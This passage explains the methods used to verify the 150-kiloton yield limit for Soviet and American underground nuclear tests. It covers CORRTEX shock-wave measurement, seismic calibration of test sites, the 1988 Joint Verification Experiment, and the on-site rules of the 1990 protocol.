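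Russia has not published the figures that would settle these cases. Its official list of 715 Soviet nuclear tests appeared in 1997. According to Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *General Summary of the Soviet Underground Nuclear Test (UNT) program*, the list gives specific yields for all the peaceful underground explosions but for only 27 of the underground tests at Semipalatinsk. It gives only a range for the other underground tests.

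## Measuring yield on site from the shock wave

Every yield estimate in the compliance dispute was based on seismic waves that had travelled through thousands of kilometres of rock. From 1983 the Reagan administration pressed for the hydrodynamic method instead. This method tracks the shock wave through the rock within a few tens of metres of the device, during the first few milliseconds after detonation.

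The idea predated the dispute. Lamb notes that the physicist Enrico Fermi used a simple version of it to estimate the yield of the first nuclear test within seconds of the blast. American laboratories had tracked the shock waves from their own underground tests since the early 1960s, and the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty of 1976 allowed observers to do the same for group explosions with a planned total yield above 150 kilotons.

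### Why a larger explosion drives a faster shock

Rock flows like a fluid only while the pressure far exceeds its strength, and granite gives way at about 40,000 atmospheres. In Lamb's model of a 150-kiloton explosion in granite, the pressure behind the shock is about 4 million atmospheres 8 metres from the explosion. It falls to 150,000 atmospheres at 30 metres, three milliseconds after detonation. The hydrodynamic phase in granite ends at about that point.

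Lamb, Sullivan and colleagues (1992), in *Hydrodynamic Methods for Monitoring Underground Nuclear Tests*, describe the motion with two equations:

M u² = f W

D = c + s u

In the first equation, M is the mass of all the rock that the shock has reached, u is the speed of the rock just behind the shock, and W is the energy of the explosion. The fraction f allows for energy that heats the rock instead of moving it, and a value of about 0.53 works well for the rocks studied. As the shock expands, the same energy moves more rock, so u falls. In the second equation, D is the speed of the shock, and c and s are constants that laboratories measure by shocking small samples of each kind of rock. For granite, c is about 2.8 kilometres per second and s is 1.45.

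With these values, the shock wave 10 metres from the device travels at about 10.7 kilometres per second for a 150-kiloton explosion in granite and about 11.9 kilometres per second for a 200-kiloton one.

Very near the device, u is so large that c hardly matters, and an ideal shock grows in the same way in any rock, with a radius proportional to time raised to the power 0.4. Analysts used the equivalent region to estimate the yields of explosions in the atmosphere, but it is of little use underground. For 150 kilotons in granite, the region ends only about 5 metres from the centre, while the canisters that hold the device and its instruments can be up to 15 metres long, so the shock has no room to settle into its ideal form. Far from the device, the shock slows to a speed set by the rock and carries less information about the yield, so the useful measurements are those made between these two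 regions.

### How CORRTEX works

The American technique was CORRTEX (Continuous Reflectometry for Radius versus Time Experiments). Its main parts were a long electrical cable and a recorder that *Test ban compliance* describes as the size of a suitcase.

A 150-kiloton test needs a hole about 650 metres deep for the device. For CORRTEX, drillers make a slightly deeper second hole beside it, called a satellite hole. The two holes must be no more than about 10 metres apart at the depth of the device. *Test ban compliance* gives roughly 50 feet, or 15 metres, but the shock from a 150-kiloton explosion would take about a millisecond to travel that far, and the cable would miss some of the most useful readings. Keeping the holes this close at such a depth takes sophisticated drilling.

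Surveyors then measure the paths of both holes with laser or gyroscopic instruments, and technicians lower the cable into the satellite hole until it reaches below the device. The cable has to survive weak early disturbances but still be crushed by the main shock.

The recorder at the surface sends an electrical pulse down the cable every 10 to 90 microseconds. Each pulse reflects from the far end and returns. When the shock reaches the cable, it crushes the cable and shorts the conductors together, so the pulses reflect from the crushed point instead. As the shock expands, that point moves up the cable and the pulses return sooner. The pulses travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so their round-trip time gives the length of intact cable to within about 5 centimetres. The recorder stores up to 4,000 of these readings. It determines when the explosion began from the burst of electromagnetic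 energy the explosion emits.

Analysts still have to convert the cable length into the radius of the shock. If the satellite hole is vertical, the device, the nearest point on the cable and the crushed point form a right-angled triangle:

R² = d² + x²

Here d is the distance between the device and the cable, and x is the length of cable that the shock has crushed above the point nearest the device. If d is 10 metres and x is 11.3 metres, the shock's radius is 15.1 metres.

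This conversion can go wrong if the cable wanders inside its hole. The cable is then longer than the straight path beside it, so the shock seems to travel farther than it does and the yield estimate is too high. Technicians can check for this by putting small loops in the cable at known depths, because the recorded length drops suddenly as the shock passes each loop. It is also hard to locate the point where the shock first touches the cable. If the hole is 10 metres from a 100-kiloton device, then between two pulses sent 10 microseconds apart the shock advances only 10 centimetres, but it can crush 1.4 metres of cable in each direction because it meets the cable side-on.

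An earlier American technique, SLIFER, used the same kind of cable in an oscillating electrical circuit whose frequency depended on the cable's length. As the shock shortened the cable, the frequency rose, and technicians tracked the rise. CORRTEX replaced SLIFER from the late 1970s because it was less sensitive to stray signals from the explosion. The Soviet Union had its own shock-wave methods, one of which reportedly used a row of switches that the shock destroyed one after another.

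### From radius to yield

The simplest way to turn the radius into a yield, and the one the Reagan administration proposed for the treaty, uses an equation called the Los Alamos Formula after the weapon laboratory in New Mexico:

R = a W^(1/3) (t/W^(1/3))^b

R is the radius of the shock in metres, W is the yield in kilotons and t is the time since detonation in milliseconds. Lamb uses a = 6.29 and b = 0.475. The cube roots express a scaling rule: an explosion with eight times the yield goes through the same stages at twice the distance and after twice the time. Collecting the powers of W gives a simpler form:

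R = 6.29 × W^0.175 × t^0.475

One millisecond after detonation, the last term equals 1. The radius is then 6.29 × 150^0.175 = 15.1 metres for 150 kilotons and 6.29 × 200^0.175 = 15.9 metres for 200 kilotons. The radius for a test that exceeds the limit by a third is therefore only 80 centimetres larger than for a test at the limit.

The radius grows so slowly with yield that a small error in measuring it causes a large error in the estimated yield. Solving the formula for W shows that the estimate rises with the radius to the power 5.7, so a radius 1 per cent too large makes the yield almost 6 per cent too high. For a 150-kiloton test, placing the shock one metre too far out at one millisecond gives an estimate of about 216 kilotons, and placing it one metre too close gives about 101. The Office of Technology Assessment puts the error at about 50 kilotons per metre. An error of 1 per cent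 in the height of a P wave changes a seismic estimate by little more than 1 per cent. The shock-wave method therefore needs far more accurate measurements, but engineers can measure a cable to within centimetres, whereas seismologists cannot control how the Earth alters a wave before it reaches them.

### Where the rock matters least

The formula can omit the type of rock only because of a pattern that American scientists noticed in their own tests. For a short time, the shock from an explosion of a given yield has nearly the same radius in all the rocks for which they had good data. Lamb calls this period the insensitive interval. For a one-kiloton explosion, he takes it to run from 0.1 to 0.5 milliseconds after detonation, and both times grow with the cube root of the yield.

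| Yield | Time after detonation | Radius of shock | Error in yield from 10 cm of radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kt | 0.1–0.5 ms | 2.1–4.5 m | 27% falling to 13% |
| 10 kt | 0.21–1.1 ms | 4.5–9.7 m | 13% falling to 6% |
| 50 kt | 0.37–1.8 ms | 7.7–17 m | 7% falling to 3% |
| 150 kt | 0.53–2.7 ms | 11–24 m | 5% falling to 2% |

The last column follows from the formula. For 150 kilotons it amounts to about 77 kilotons per metre at the start of the interval and 36 at the end. (Lamb and colleagues print 58 and 27, but those are the values for 100 kilotons.)

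The two equations for the shock suggest how such an interval can arise. Wet tuff, a rock formed from volcanic ash, is less dense than granite, so the same explosion at first drives a faster shock through it. But the constant c is only about 1.45 kilometres per second in wet tuff, half its value in granite, so the shock in tuff later slows down more. The shock in granite catches up, and for a 100-kiloton explosion the two have the same radius after about 1.6 milliseconds.

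Any two rocks with this pattern of differences will have a crossing point somewhere, but it is more surprising that many pairs cross at about the same time. Lamb and colleagues traced this to a correlation between the constants for different rocks. They found it among silicates, the family that includes granite and tuff, and separately among carbonates such as limestone. The physics of shocks does not require the correlation, and in 1988 Lamb warned that some other rocks do not follow it. The formula is therefore empirical, and nearly all the evidence for it comes from Nevada. At a new site, analysts must first establish that the rock belongs to a family for which the formula works.

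The State Department gave a different explanation in 1986. It said the method was largely independent of the rock if the measurements came from the "strong shock" region, the zone near the device where an ideal shock behaves the same way in all rocks. Lamb pointed out that the insensitive interval lies well outside that zone. If the interval were inside it, b would be 0.4 instead of 0.475. The difference matters because the formula would hold everywhere if the State Department were right, whereas a pattern in the Nevada data may fail somewhere else.

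### A success and a failure

To apply the formula, analysts calculate a separate yield from each reading of time and radius. If the method is working, these yields form a U when plotted against time. They start too high, fall and level out during the insensitive interval, then rise again as the rock's properties begin to dominate. The analysts average the values from the flat part. Because the position of the interval depends on the yield itself, they start with a guessed yield and repeat the calculation until the result converges.

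Lamb applied the formula to SLIFER data from Piledriver, an American test in granite with an announced yield of 62 kilotons, because all the CORRTEX data were still secret. The estimated yields formed a clear U, and their average over the insensitive interval was very close to 62 kilotons.

He then tried the method on a small explosion in alluvium, the loose sand and gravel that fills desert valleys. Its real yield was secret, so the data came in a scaled form that should have given one kiloton. The results ranged from 30 to 82 per cent of the true value and did not form a U. Their average over the interval was about 60 per cent. If the method underestimated larger yields by the same proportion, a 250-kiloton test would appear to comply with the 150-kiloton limit.

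Loose ground alone probably does not explain this failure. Pound and Kent (1990), in *Yield Determination Uncertainties Using the Strong-Shock Algorithm*, analysed 43 American tests above 40 kilotons, including three in alluvium. They fitted a separate value of a to each group of tests and got 6.176 for alluvium, compared with 6.085 for all the tests together. The common value would therefore overstate the yields of the three alluvium tests by only about 9 per cent. Three tests are a small sample, but they suggest that alluvium causes serious trouble mainly when the explosion is small. Lamb says that difficulties with small explosions in alluvium were not uncommon. Analysts can at least tell from the missing U that they should not trust the average.

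### Three other methods of calculation

Analysts can use readings from outside the insensitive interval if they have data from an earlier explosion of known yield in the same rock. In this method, called similar explosion scaling, they use the cube-root rule to stretch or shrink the earlier curve of radius against time until it matches the new one. But Lamb reports that the method sometimes led to unexpected errors because rocks that seemed alike differed too much. The United States also had no earlier explosion of its own at a Soviet site to use for comparison.

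Another approach, which Lamb calls semi-analytical modelling, is to put the measured properties of the rock into simplified equations like the two above and find the yield that best fits the readings. Lamb and his colleagues tested their version on computer simulations and on the six underground explosions with suitable public data, and it gave yields accurate to within 8 per cent. The estimates become less accurate as the shock weakens. In one example that Lamb cites, measurements 8 metres from an explosion of about 10.4 kilotons gave a yield of 10.3 kilotons, but measurements at 13.5 metres gave 7.9.

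The most elaborate method is a full numerical simulation of the shock. It can account for explosions that are not spherical and for changes in the rock's structure under pressure, and it can use readings taken after the rock stops behaving like a fluid. However, the added complexity does not improve the yield estimate without detailed data on how the rock responds to pressure, and scientists had such data for only a few kinds of rock.

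### How accurate the method is

The State Department claimed that shock-wave yields for Nevada tests above 50 kilotons agreed with radiochemical yields to within 15 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. Its claimed factor of 1.3 for Soviet tests also applied only above 50 kilotons. Some scientists who knew the method thought the real factor would be somewhat larger.

In 1988 the evidence for these claims was weaker than it seemed. The United States had used CORRTEX on about 100 tests, but nearly always with the cable in the same hole as the device. It had used a separate satellite hole, as it proposed to do in the Soviet Union, only a few times. SLIFER data from satellite holes existed for several tens of older tests. According to Lamb, nobody had yet comprehensively reviewed the method's accuracy.

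Pound and Kent's study for the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency came closest. They considered how much *a* varied from test to test and the error in locating the shock, which they put at 18.5 centimetres either way. For yields above about 40 kilotons, they found an uncertainty of 24 to 28 per cent, close to the State Department's factor of 1.3. Their estimate is probably cautious, because their procedure gives extreme errors the same weight as typical ones. Combining the two errors in the usual way gives a factor of just under 1.2 for a 150-kiloton test, which agrees with the Office of Technology Assessment's figure of about 1.2 for Nevada.

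The method may not do as well elsewhere. More than half of the 43 tests were in water-saturated tuff, and only one was in granite. Pound and Kent also used only records that contained valid readings. They warn that shock-wave records with none may be hard to recognise without already knowing the yield. For some tests, the official yields they used as a standard took shock-wave measurements into account, so the comparison was not wholly independent.

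### Small and lopsided explosions

The method becomes less accurate as the yield falls. Pound and Kent calculated an uncertainty of 33 per cent at 10 kilotons, 46 per cent at 2 and 57 per cent at 1. At lower yields the insensitive interval is closer to the device, so the same survey error has a larger effect on the yield estimate. To measure a test of 10 kilotons, the cable would have to pass within about 4 metres of the centre, usually at a depth of about 250 metres. Lamb thought holes this close together were at or beyond the limit of existing drilling techniques.

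The shock from a small explosion may also not yet be spherical, as the formula assumes, when it reaches the cable. A long canister can produce a more cylindrical shock, and the cable then registers only part of the yield. In a tunnel, energy can run ahead along an open passage and crush the cable before the main shock arrives. A layer of dense rock above the device can slow the part of the shock that travels upwards. A single cable cannot reliably reveal these distortions because it tracks the shock along only one line. The same effects occur in large tests, but the shock has more distance to become spherical before it reaches the cable.

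Lamb concluded that the method is unreliable for verifying limits below several tens of kilotons. It cannot detect secret tests, because monitors need advance notice, a hole beside the device and about ten weeks on site. Limits on canisters would keep the shock wave spherical, but they would also restrict how the host country tested its weapons. A longer stay by foreign monitors also puts more of the host's secrets at risk.

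### Is the method "direct"?

Officials who told Congress that the shock-wave method was direct were partly right. The shock crosses only 10 or 20 metres of rock before it reaches the cable, and inspectors can take samples of that rock. The shock does not pass through the mantle on the way, so the method avoids the test-site bias. At an uncalibrated test site, this gives it an advantage over distant seismic stations.

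The choice of constants in the formula can still bias the estimate, although one official went so far as to claim that the method by itself removed any possibility of bias. Lamb uses 6.29 for a, while Pound and Kent's best value is 6.085. If a shock has a radius of 15.1 metres after one millisecond, the formula gives a yield of 150 kilotons with Lamb's value and about 181 with Pound and Kent's. The two values come from different sets of tests, and an analyst who picks the wrong one will make the same error every time. Lamb reports that one group's estimates had shifted by tens of per cent when it changed its constants.

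The type of rock can also bias the yield estimate. Pound and Kent's single granite test fits a value of 6.221. If that is typical of granite, their overall value would make a 150-kiloton test in granite look like 170 kilotons. The granite value lies within the scatter of the others, so one test cannot show that granite differs, but the rock at Shagan River was also harder than most of the rock in Nevada.

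The design of the device also affects the estimate. Lamb and colleagues cite simulations in which yield estimates for perfectly spherical explosions were wrong by up to 20 per cent, because different devices passed different shares of their energy to the shock. The country that built the device might know about such an error, but the monitor could not detect it. CORRTEX takes thousands of readings, but they all come from one cable near one device, so a mistake in the survey or an unusual design affects all of them. According to press reports, the American shock-wave estimates for the first joint explosion of 1988 were above the expected yield, while the seismic estimate matched it.

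The method's main strength is that its errors have different causes from those of seismology. A shock-wave measurement depends on the device and the rock within about 25 metres of it, while a seismic estimate also depends on the mantle and everything else between the test site and the distant stations. Shock-wave measurements could therefore supply the known yields that seismologists lacked at Shagan River. After a few such measurements, there would be little need to repeat them at every test.

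## Calibrating a test site with explosions of known yield

To calibrate a test site, analysts take an explosion whose yield they know from some other source, measure its magnitude, and use the two numbers to fix the magnitude-yield relation for that site. They can then estimate any other explosion there by comparison:

Y = Y₀ × 10^((M − M₀)/B)

Y₀ and M₀ are the yield and magnitude of the calibration explosion, M is the magnitude of the test in question, and B is the slope. Suppose a calibration explosion of 119 kilotons has a magnitude of 6.10 and a later test has a magnitude of 6.18. With a slope of 0.75, the later test released about 152 kilotons.

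The test-site bias cancels out of this equation because the mantle under the site weakens the P waves from both explosions by the same proportion. Calibration therefore removes a systematic error shared by every explosion at the site. It does not remove random error, and it adds a little, because the random error in M₀ affects every later estimate.

The cancellation works only if the waves from both explosions pass through similar rock, which was not the case at Shagan River. P waves varied across the site, so Sykes divided it into three parts and added 0.145 to magnitudes from the northeast and 0.067 to those from the middle zone. With his slope, an analyst who calibrated in the southwest and ignored the difference would estimate a 150-kiloton test in the northeast at about 98 kilotons.

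### The exchange planned in 1974

The protocol to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which FAS reproduces, required each country to provide the yield, date, time, depth and coordinates of two weapon tests from each "geophysically distinct" testing area. The yields were to be as close as possible to 150 kilotons, and at least 15 kilotons. A country with data on only one suitable test could provide data on a second after its next suitable test, and neither country had to conduct a test solely for calibration.

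An error in the slope matters less when the calibration explosion's yield is close to the limit. If the true slope is 0.75 and an analyst uses 0.9, calibrating with a 15-kiloton explosion would lead the analyst to estimate a 150-kiloton test at about 102 kilotons. Calibrating with a 120-kiloton explosion would give an estimate of about 145 kilotons.

The two countries were also to exchange geological data, which would help analysts allow for differences in coupling and draw boundaries between areas. At Shagan River, Ringdal and Marshall separated their three subareas along two mapped faults. But they could not have learned from a map how much the P waves differed between subareas, and two calibration tests at the same end of the area would not have revealed the difference.

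The main objection to the exchange was that nobody could check the declared yields, and a false Y₀ would change every later estimate in proportion. But a large lie would have conflicted with other evidence. If the Soviet Union had declared a 300-kiloton explosion as 150, the implied bias between the sites would have been almost 0.6 magnitude units, but separate studies put it at 0.35 to 0.45. A lie that shifted the bias by only about 0.1 units would have been much harder to notice, and with a slope of 0.75 it could have hidden a true yield about a third above the declared one. An independent measurement of even one calibration explosion would reduce the size of the lie that could go unnoticed.

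### Private seismic stations near the test sites

Scientists outside government put instruments near the test sites before the official exchange. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to set up seismic stations near each country's test site. According to van der Vink and Paine, the partners installed three temporary stations around the Soviet site. Under a second agreement in June 1987, they moved these stations and planned two more.

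The partners had no Soviet nuclear tests to record in the first months because Moscow had suspended testing from August 1985 until February 1987. They could still study how seismic waves travelled through the region, and they fired conventional explosions of about 10 tons as a source of known size. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviet Scientists Call Blast Tests a Success* describes how, in April 1988, Gorbachev's adviser Evgeni Velikhov watched a seismograph at Deep Springs, California, record a small conventional blast 130 miles away in Nevada. The American and Soviet scientists said the result indicated that modern equipment could verify a complete test ban.

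The recording supports part of that claim by showing that a nearby station can detect a very small explosion. But monitors would also have to tell a nuclear test from a mine blast and find tests that someone had tried to muffle.

The blasts were less useful for checking the 150-kiloton limit. Ten tons is one fifteen-thousandth of that limit, and across that range an error of 0.02 in the slope would change the estimated yield by almost 30 per cent. A chemical explosion also may not produce the same signal as a nuclear explosion of equal energy.

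The stations had more effect as a precedent, because they showed that the Soviet government would accept foreign instruments. In July 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install 12 stations in the Soviet Union, which would have continued the private work under government control. The White House rejected the plan while criticising seismologists for having "no hard data" on Soviet explosions. In June 1988 the administration told a House committee that comparing data from stations on Soviet territory with CORRTEX results "would serve no practical purpose".

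That answer left out calibration, in which analysts use seismic records of an explosion measured with CORRTEX to estimate the yields of others at the same site. By then, IRIS, a consortium of American universities, had arranged a programme with the Soviet Academy and the Geological Survey that was to include about 20 stations in the Soviet Union.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

American and Soviet weapon scientists met in Geneva in 1987 to help diplomats decide how to verify the treaty. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, the two governments agreed to let their experts compare methods on real explosions. They announced the plan in December 1987, and the Soviet flag was flying at the Nevada test site by January. US Secretary of State George Shultz and Soviet foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze signed the detailed agreement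 at the Moscow summit in late May 1988.

The agreement provided for one explosion at each country's site, with a yield between 100 and 150 kilotons. Both countries would measure both explosions on site, by tracking the shock wave through the rock, and could take seismic measurements as well. As agreed, each country also gave the other the yields of five earlier tests.

The United States fired the first explosion, Kearsarge, in Nevada on 17 August 1988. American technicians put CORRTEX cables in both the satellite hole and the hole that held the device. Van der Vink and Paine cite a Washington Post report that the system measured about 155 to 163 kilotons, and they presume that each figure came from a different hole. Taken literally, both readings exceeded the treaty limit. The Soviet news agency TASS published an article headed "American CORRTEX Registers American 'Violation'", in which it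 said that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons, as planned.

The chief American negotiator, Paul Robinson, said the yield was clearly below the limit. If it was 140 kilotons, the CORRTEX readings were 11 to 16 per cent too high, well within the claimed factor of 1.3. The Soviet seismologists' accuracy is harder to judge, because matching the planned yield was partly luck. They also had an easier task than the American seismologists, because the United States had announced the yields of some of its Nevada tests.

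The Soviet Union fired the second explosion at Shagan River on 14 September. That day, the White House claimed that the two explosions had demonstrated "the effectiveness and nonintrusiveness of CORRTEX" and that Moscow should now accept its routine use (Reagan Library, 1988). The Post had reported the high readings from Nevada six days earlier.

Sykes cites a New York Times report of 30 October that American and Soviet shock-wave measurements of the Soviet explosion gave 115 and 122 kilotons, respectively. Several groups of seismologists also estimated the yield from their own records. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, combined body waves and surface waves and obtained 113 kilotons. Priestley, Walter and colleagues (1990), in *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion*, used Lg waves from four stations within 750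 kilometres of the explosion.

| Explosion | Method | Published yield | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kearsarge | American shock-wave measurement, two cables | 155–163 kt | Washington Post, cited by van der Vink and Paine |
| Kearsarge | Soviet seismic estimate from distant stations | 140 kt | TASS, cited by van der Vink and Paine |
| Shagan River | American shock-wave measurement | 115 kt | New York Times, cited by Sykes |
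| Shagan River | Soviet shock-wave measurement | 122 kt | New York Times, cited by Sykes |
| Shagan River | Body and surface waves combined | 113 kt | Sykes and Ekstrom |
| Shagan River | Surface waves alone | at most 145 kt | Sykes and Ekstrom, cited by Sykes |
| Shagan River | P and Lg waves from distant stations | 113–117 kt | Ringdal and Marshall |
| Shagan River | Lg waves from nearby stations | 118 kt | Priestley and colleagues |

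Apart from the surface-wave maximum, all the figures for the Soviet explosion lie within 8 per cent of one another. That is closer than the claimed accuracy of any method, so some of the agreement must be luck. The seismologists' papers also came out after the New York Times had printed the shock-wave results. But Sykes and Ekstrom used calibration curves they derived earlier, and Ringdal and Marshall relied on the 1965 crater explosion, so neither pair had much freedom to adjust the answer.

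The estimate by Priestley and colleagues is also evidence about the test-site bias. They converted their Lg magnitude, 5.97, to a yield with a relation from Nevada and made no correction for the difference between the sites. Doing the same with P waves would have given a yield of about 350 kilotons, assuming a bias of 0.35 and a slope of 0.75. Seismologists would expect this contrast if the hot mantle under Nevada causes most of the bias, since Lg waves travel through the crust.

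### What one explosion per site can prove

A single calibration explosion reduces the uncertainty less than one might expect. The next table gives the uncertainty for a later test at the same site if the shock-wave yield has an uncertainty factor of 1.3 and each seismic measurement has a random uncertainty factor of 1.33. Seismologists achieved the factor of 1.33 in Nevada by combining several kinds of wave. The last column also uses the earlier studies of the bias, assuming that their uncertainty is a factor of 1.4.

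| Calibration explosions | Using calibration alone | Using earlier bias studies too |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no estimate | 1.55 |
| 1 | 1.62 | 1.47 |
| 2 | 1.49 | 1.43 |
| 6 | 1.39 | 1.38 |
| 10 | 1.36 | 1.36 |

Calibrating with one explosion alone gives slightly worse estimates than the bias studies did without it. After six, most of the remaining uncertainty is the random error of the test being measured. The table assumes errors in the shock-wave yields are independent, but if the formula for converting radius into yield is wrong for the rock at that site, more explosions will not average the error away.

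A single explosion can expose a large error in the assumed bias more easily than a small one. A P-wave estimate of 115 kilotons, made with a bias of 0.35, would have been about 180 kilotons with the correction of 0.2 that the United States adopted in 1977, which is hard to reconcile with the shock-wave measurements of 115 and 122 kilotons. Those measurements cannot show whether the bias was 0.35 or 0.45, because that difference changes the estimate by a factor of only 1.36.

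The joint explosion was also an easy case because it was large, both governments had agreed on its size in advance, and the host was cooperating. It could not show how well the shock-wave method would work on a small test or one in a canister that made measurement difficult, or whether P waves from other parts of Shagan River would follow the same relation.

American scientists already had a magnitude-yield relation for Nevada, but they had seldom placed a CORRTEX cable in a separate satellite hole. Kearsarge let them compare a reading from such a cable with their own radiochemical analysis of the explosion.

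Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical delegation in Nevada, thought the experiment's main achievement was the chance to talk with American nuclear physicists, rather than any monitoring procedure. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies credits the experiment with building the confidence that made ratification possible in 1990.

### Checking the relation against declared yields

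If accurate, the five earlier Soviet yields could have done more than the joint explosion to determine the magnitude-yield relation. The US government had them but refused to publish them. Van der Vink and Paine report that the Natural Resources Defense Council and a lawyers' group sued for their release. According to sworn testimony in the case, a Soviet deputy foreign minister said his side had proposed publishing the data and the Americans had refused. The former American ambassador to the testing talks declared that the two sides had never agreed to release the data. The court dismissed the suit after the Soviet Union dissolved.

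Researchers outside government therefore had to rely on the yields that Bocharov and colleagues published in 1989. One co-author was V. N. Mikhailov, almost certainly the man who had led the delegation in Nevada. He was well placed to know the yields but was not an independent source.

A better check is Sykes's finding that these yields agree closely with an equation calibrated without them. Adding the published yields to the fit hardly changed the equation, and he got nearly the same constant from surface waves. If the published yields were false, their errors would have had to match errors in calculations that did not use them.

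The check also covered small explosions. Bocharov and colleagues reported a yield of 16 kilotons for a test on 10 February 1972, and Sykes calculated 18 kilotons from its P waves. The agreement is useful because CORRTEX was unreliable at that size.

For larger tests, he compared magnitudes with four yields. Three were published values of 125, 140 and 165 kilotons, and the fourth was 119 kilotons for the joint explosion, the average of the two newspaper figures. He fixed the slope of the line at 0.8 and measured how far the magnitudes scattered around it. The standard deviation was 0.046 for P waves after adjusting for location, 0.035 for Lg waves and 0.018 for the average of the two. These correspond to uncertainty factors in yield of about 1.30, 1.22 and 1.11. The last factor is probably too low, because averaging P and Lg waves with independent errors should have reduced the scatter only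 to about 0.029, and four explosions are too few to measure scatter well.

Van der Vink and Paine made a similar comparison between four published yields and estimates from Lg waves recorded in Norway. Every estimate was within a factor of 1.3 of the published yield, which matched the accuracy claimed for CORRTEX even though the waves were recorded far from the explosions. The later comparison by Howe and colleagues with the yields Russia announced is consistent with this result.

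Sykes estimated the remaining uncertainty in his calibration curve at no more than a factor of about 1.2. For explosions above 60 kilotons, this was now the largest source of error. The random error was typically a factor of only 1.14 after he averaged P and Lg waves. If the two errors are independent, they combine to a factor of about 1.25, slightly better than the 1.3 that the Office of Technology Assessment had expected from a calibrated site.

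The improvement came too late to help much with new tests at Shagan River. After two explosions leaked radioactive material in February 1989, a protest movement in Kazakhstan demanded the site's closure. The last test there took place on 19 October that year, 13 months after the joint explosion. The Soviet Union planned to move its testing to Novaya Zemlya, where the rock was different and no foreign expert had measured a yield on site. Sykes thought one or a few CORRTEX measurements would be enough to calibrate that site too, but the last Soviet nuclear test took place there on 24 October 1990.

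## The 1990 rules for on-site measurement

By 1988 both governments accepted that foreign technicians could measure a test on site, but they had not agreed on how often. The United States wanted the right to use CORRTEX at every large test and had pressed for this since 1983. In December 1987 the Soviet Union had agreed to only one or two measurements at its site. Many seismologists thought a few measurements would be enough to calibrate the site.

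### Every large test, or just a few

The Reagan administration argued that seismic measurements from a distance, with an uncertainty of a factor of two, were too inaccurate for effective verification. Lamb quotes the administration's claim that hydrodynamic methods would reduce the uncertainty to an acceptable level "without danger of compromising other sensitive information" about the device. The administration claimed an uncertainty of a factor of 1.3 for Soviet tests. According to van der Vink and Paine, this figure was based on four trials in Nevada with the cable in a separate hole from the device. The figure also applied only to kinds of rock in which the United States had tested, a condition that officials often left out in public.

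Routine measurement had an advantage over calibration because it gave evidence about the test itself rather than about nearby tests. One or two calibration explosions could not represent every part of Shagan River or show how the shock wave would behave in an unusual hole. But after about six calibration explosions, more would add little. That is a good reason to measure several tests and any unusual ones, but a weaker reason to measure every large test indefinitely.

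Others argued that calibrated seismology would do about as well as CORRTEX. The Office of Technology Assessment had concluded in 1988 that CORRTEX would not be significantly better. Van der Vink and Paine add that officials compared the two methods unfairly. The factor of 1.3 for CORRTEX assumed strict rules on how the host placed the device and detailed knowledge of the surrounding rock. With the same rules and knowledge, seismologists could have improved their estimates. Seismic stations could also monitor for secret tests, which CORRTEX could not.

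Administration witnesses called the congressional study "flawed" at a House hearing on 28 June 1988, but gave no technical reasons. The Committee on Foreign Affairs asked them to supply some for the record, and none arrived. In a foreword to the printed transcript, the committee's chairman called the charges "unsupportable and unsubstantiated". Yields that Soviet scientists published the next year gave the study more support, though the officials' silence does not prove it right.

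Soviet motives are less clear. A foreign ministry official told Paine in Moscow in November 1990 that Soviet policy had changed after an 18-month halt in testing failed to sway the US government. He said Soviet negotiators then mainly wanted to avoid offending the Reagan and Bush administrations, because they hoped for agreements on strategic weapons and on conventional forces in Europe. Van der Vink and Paine also speculate that Soviet weapon scientists, who had welcomed the American proposal, saw it as a way to relieve domestic pressure for a complete halt to testing. If either explanation is right, the Soviet Union's eventual acceptance of routine measurement is weak evidence that the method was technically necessary.

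### Did the demand delay a test ban?

Critics charged that Washington insisted on CORRTEX because negotiating over it would use up time. The best evidence comes from Frank Gaffney, an opponent of a test ban who had recently left his post as a deputy assistant secretary of defense. In September 1988 he wrote that some people in the government regarded the technique's limitations "as virtues", because the longer the two countries discussed a method that was useless for monitoring a complete ban, the easier it would be to resist demands for one. White House officials privately told *Scientific American* much the same thing that year, saying they hoped apparent progress would draw attention away from campaigners for a complete ban.

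Van der Vink and Paine also cite a time when the United States passed up a chance to collect data. In 1979 American negotiators proposed a US seismic station at Obninsk, a Russian city. The Soviet side accepted a few months later, but by then the US government had decided that it could not supply the equipment. This is poor evidence for a strategy of delay, because Jimmy Carter was still president and wanted a complete ban, and the stated obstacle was export controls that followed the Soviet intervention in Afghanistan.

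The wider charge also has a reasonable answer. The Reagan and Bush administrations openly said that further limits on testing were against the national interest, so they did not need an argument about instruments to hide that view. They also needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve the 1974 treaty, and several senators had said they would not trust a limit that the United States could not measure. A president who sincerely wanted to ratify the treaty would have had to satisfy those senators.

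Both accounts can be true, since a demand can win over doubtful senators and also postpone a ban. But the Bush administration's conduct in 1990 fits the charge of delay. When it submitted the two treaties to the Senate with the new rules complete, it said a further period of implementation, of unspecified length, had to come before any new restriction on testing.

### What the protocol allowed

The two governments wrote the new rules into a protocol that replaced the short one of 1974. *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* (1974) contains the new protocol and the original articles. The protocol gives the monitoring country a set of rights, and that country decides at each test whether to use them. Most of these rights depend on the test's planned yield.

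| Planned yield | What the monitoring country may do |
|---|---|
| Above 50 kt | Measure the shock wave on site, record seismic waves at designated stations in the host country, or both; inspect the site only if it does not measure the shock wave |
| Above 35 kt and up to 50 kt | Inspect the site |
| 35 kt or less | Nothing on the basis of yield alone |

Under the protocol, a country that measures a test's shock wave gives up the separate inspection for that test, probably because a team preparing the measurement already has to study the rock and the hole. Summaries sometimes omit this exception. For example, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)* lists inspections for all planned tests above 35 kilotons.

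An inspection lets the visitors collect their own information about the test conditions and check what the host has told them. Each country has also designated stations for seismic recording, so analysts can use waves, such as Lg, that have travelled a shorter distance and mostly through the crust.

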